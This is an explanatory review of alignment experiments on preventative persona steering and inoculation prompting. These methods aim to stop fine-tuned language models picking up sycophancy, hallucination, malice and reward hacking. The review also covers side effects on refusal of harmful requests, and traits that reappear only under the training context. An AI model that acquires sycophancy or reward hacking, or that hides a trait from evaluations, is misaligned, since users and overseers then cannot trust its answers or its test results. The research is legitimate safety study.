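In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the method on data with no bad behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, each in 20 question-and-answer versions. They expected a side effect, because a true fact that is new to the model looks much like an invented one. Training on such facts might therefore make the model more likely to hallucinate.

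Two methods brought the model's hallucination score back to its ordinary level of about 20 out of 100, but their side effects differed greatly. The table shows how many of the new facts the model got right when Chen and Arditi rephrased the questions.

| Model | New facts correct |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Preventative steering, strength 1.25 | 79% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, vector subtracted from the finished model, strength 2 | 37% |

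Preventative steering did not lower the MMLU score, but the steered model got about 140 fewer facts right than the undefended one. MMLU could not detect this loss because it tests knowledge from before fine-tuning. Chen and Arditi call the side effects of steering minor, but the loss matters to a company that fine-tunes a model to add facts.

They also steered while training on correct medical answers and on answers that the model itself had written. MMLU scores again barely changed. Malice was already near zero, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero, so the vector changed the model even though the data did not promote the trait. The drop in hallucination may not be a pure gain, because a model can also avoid inventing facts by declining to answer more often, which neither the trait score nor MMLU would detect.

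The same overshoot can affect a trait that developers want to keep. Grant and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on optimistic answers raised its optimism score from 77.7 to 88.7. With steering, the score ended at 67.5, well below the original, while with inoculation prompts it ended at 78.5.

### Refusal of harmful requests

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering changes how often a model complies with harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic answers or on answers with invented facts, and added the matching persona vector at one layer, with strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. At each strength they measured the trait, coherence, and performance on MMLU and three safety benchmarks. One of these, HarmBench, is a set of harmful requests with a classifier that decides whether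 the model complied with each one. The share it complied with is the attack success rate.

| Trait in the data and vector | Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
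| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9 |

The hallucination vector affected refusal far more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still scored above 96 for hallucination. On Llama, attack success fell to 14.5% at strength 2.25 and then rose.

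Much of this improvement probably comes from steering undoing damage caused by fine-tuning. Without steering, attack success on Llama was 61% after training on invented facts but only 8% after training on sycophantic answers, so training on invented facts apparently weakened the model's refusals by itself. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering counteracts this effect. They give no attack success rates for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether steering restored the original level of refusal or exceeded it. They also report results only for the unsafe requests in XSTest, a benchmark that also contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model that refused both kinds would look perfectly safe on these measures.

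Results were less favourable on XSTest than on HarmBench. Even with strong hallucination steering, Qwen2.5-7B complied with roughly 25% to 30% of XSTest's unsafe requests and Qwen2.5-14B with 37% to 43%. With sycophancy steering, the direction of the change in compliance differed across benchmarks in every model. For Qwen2.5-14B, compliance rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest, stayed the same on HarmBench and fell slightly on StrongREJECT, the third benchmark.

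Each of these figures comes from one training run, and Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Some of the effects are large enough to be credible anyway. The HarmBench rates that they report to one decimal place all fit a test of 159 requests. If the test was that size, the hallucination vector reduced successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 115 to 7, while the sycophancy vector raised them on Llama from 13 to 19, which could easily be chance. They also guessed the steering layers for Qwen2.5-14B by scaling up from the smaller Qwen model.

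MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of strengths. MMLU questions are harmless, so they don't test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and the score depends only on which options the model picks. Fine-tuning can make a model much more likely to help with a dangerous request without changing any of those answers. Coherence scores don't detect this change either, because fluent refusals and fluent harmful instructions are both coherent.

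A simple geometric account would explain why a vector for one trait affects refusal. Let r̂ be a direction of length 1 along which activations move when the model refuses. Adding αv to an activation then moves it along r̂ by

α(v · r̂)

Persona vectors come from differences between whole answers, so the dot product of a persona vector and a refusal direction can be nonzero. The hallucination vector is computed by comparing fabricated answers with answers that presumably admit ignorance more often, so it may point partly away from refusal. If so, adding it during training would make the model more willing to answer, and the model would learn less of that willingness from the data. Once the vector is removed, the model would refuse more than one trained without the defense. If the dot product is positive, the model would instead refuse less. Tang and colleagues did not measure the angle between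 the vectors and a refusal direction, so this remains a guess.

Steering finished models provides separate evidence of overlap. Tang and colleagues cite several studies, including *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) and *Steering Externalities* (2026), as evidence that steering towards one behaviour can weaken refusal even when it produces the intended behaviour. Those studies used neither persona vectors nor steering during training. The new audit also steered finished models, but it measured only the trait and coherence in those tests, not refusal.

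### Harmless lessons in the same data

Training data with an unwanted trait usually also contain something worth learning. Kaczér and colleagues found that steering can suppress the narrow task along with the broad trait, but their narrow task was itself harmful. Grant and colleagues used their malicious answers written in capital letters to measure how well a model still learns a harmless behavior, writing in capitals.

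On the questions used to calibrate the defences, the share of capital letters fell from 99.4% without a defence to 50.8% with steering at strength 2 and to 54.8% with inoculation prompts drawn from a set of three. On a second set of questions, the prompts reduced the share more than steering did, so the test gives no reason to prefer either method. The table gives the results on the second set of questions for a range of strengths. A smaller set of prompts is a stronger defence.

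| Defence | Malice score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Ten prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Five prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| One prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

No setting in this experiment both removed nearly all of the malice and kept the capital letters. This result is unexpected if the defences work only by supplying the malice in the training answers, because neither defence supplies capital letters.

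Part of the explanation may be that the model learns the whole lesson in a setting that then disappears. With steering, the layers after the vector train on h + αv and later receive a new activation h′ without the vector. By the rule for a single gradient step, what they learned carries over in proportion to the overlap between the two inputs. If h and h′ are perpendicular to v, the overlap is

- h·h′ + α²‖v‖² with the vector still present
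- h·h′ after its removal

The share of the learning that remains after removal is therefore h·h′ / (h·h′ + α²‖v‖²), which shrinks as α grows. This applies to everything these layers learn, including capitals.

Dilution of the lesson cannot be the main reason at strength 2, because a random vector of the same length would dilute it just as much, yet hardly protects against malice. The content of the vector or prompt must matter too. Perhaps the model learns to write in capitals as part of how a malicious character writes, and stops when that character is gone.

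Grant and colleagues tested this kind of association for prompts. Training with a single prompt that asked for capitals without mentioning malice produced just 18% of the usual malice, compared with at least 92% for prompts with neutral instructions or random facts. A prompt that describes part of what the model would learn from the data can therefore keep it from learning most of the rest, while an arbitrary prompt has little effect.

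The side effect depends on how the model is trained. With the set of three malicious prompts, the model learned only 9% as much capitalisation as an undefended model after one epoch, but 51% as much after three, so a short test would exaggerate the loss. The recipe of Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, which uses a smaller LoRA and a higher learning rate, was more selective. With it, the prompt about capitalisation left 79% of the malice, and a single malicious prompt left 39% of the capitalisation. This helps to explain why their experiments with Spanish and capitalisation separated the two traits fairly well.

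Side effects depend on the model and the pair of traits. On Llama-3.1-8B, one fixed prompt reduced malice from 93.4 to 2.5 while the model still wrote 83% of its letters in capitals, the harmless trait. Steering at strength 6 kept 97% of the capitals but left malice at 49.1. When capitals were the unwanted trait and Spanish the harmless one, weak steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct removed the capitals almost completely, and the model still learned Spanish. Inoculation prompts blocked both traits, however many prompts the set contained.

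### Traits that return under particular prompts

A defended model may have learned a trait but show it only in some contexts. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalisation. If every training example starts with the same prompt, the model can associate what it learns with that prompt, even when the prompt has nothing to do with the trait. The model then shows less of the trait when tested without the prompt, and the experimenter may wrongly attribute the reduction to the prompt's meaning rather than to the change of context.

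Their remedy is to rephrase the prompt from one example to the next, so that no fixed wording can serve as a cue. They examined how much such changes of context distort results in seven setups with inoculation prompts. Rephrasing restored more of both the wanted and the unwanted trait at test time, as did the larger prompt sets in the capitals test. Some of inoculation prompting's apparent success therefore comes from the model failing to learn anything that carries over to other contexts.

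Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, approach the problem from the other side. They note that a model trained only with inoculation prompts never sees an example of how to behave when nobody requests the unwanted trait. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, supplies some:

1. Select a small set of training answers that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In the main experiments, these are 5% of the data.
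2. Repeat them until they fill 25% of the training run, and pair them with varied prompts that do not request the unwanted trait. Some are unrelated to it, and some forbid it.
3. Give every other example the usual inoculation prompt.

They tested this on six combinations of model and traits, with three training runs each. After ordinary inoculation, models still showed some of the unwanted trait under prompts that did not request it. The stratified version reduced this leakage in all six setups and on average kept more of the wanted trait. It also produced less emergent misalignment than ordinary inoculation in all three setups with harmful advice.

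Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the gain. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the same examples equally often but with the inoculation prompt, the results improved less. Errors in step 1 increased leakage substantially when they put answers with the unwanted trait among the clean ones, but had comparatively little effect when they left clean answers among the inoculated ones. A developer with an unreliable classifier should therefore include in the clean set only the answers most certain to be clean.

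The trait remains available to anyone who asks for it. To weaken this access, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced a share q of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. Expression of the trait under that prompt then fell roughly as

1 − q

so replacing half of the answers, the most they tried, removed only about half of the trait. They did not search systematically for other prompts that might bring it out.

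These two studies concern only prompts, but other experiments have checked steering. Grant and colleagues trained all their models with one short system prompt, then tested them with the default Qwen system prompt. This change lowered the undefended model's malice score by only 6.7 points, but it lowered the steered model's score from 33.3 to 4.8 and the inoculated model's from about 32 to 1.2. Most of the malice that remains after either defence is therefore tied to the training context. Under the training prompt, 30% of the steered model's answers scored 50 or more for malice, but testing with only the default prompt would make the defence look nearly perfect.

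*Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* (Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods more directly by testing the finished models with the inoculation prompt put back. Steered models showed less of the unwanted trait than inoculated ones in a sycophancy test on maths problems, a test with obviously false trivia answers and simple language tasks. In a fourth setting, with data that taught reward hacking, the two were about equal.

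Restoring the inoculation prompt at test time is a harder test for the inoculated model, because the steered model never saw that prompt in training. The corresponding cue for the steered model is its vector. A user of a hosted model cannot add the vector but can write prompts that move the activations in a similar direction. Samyani and colleagues therefore also tested the system prompts they had used to compute the vector, and the steered models were still less misaligned on average.

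The differences in misalignment are small. A reader pointed out that even the undefended models gave misaligned answers only 1.4% of the time after training on reward hacking and 2.6% after training on false trivia, and that the test used eight questions. Sampling more answers per question cannot make up for having so few questions. The sycophancy and language results do not have this problem, but they come from much simpler tasks.

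Using an inoculation prompt at test time does not always bring the trait back in full. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that models with 6.9 billion parameters kept part of their protection even with the prompt present. In the reward-hacking setting of Samyani and colleagues, the inoculated model was less misaligned under its own inoculation prompt than the undefended model was.
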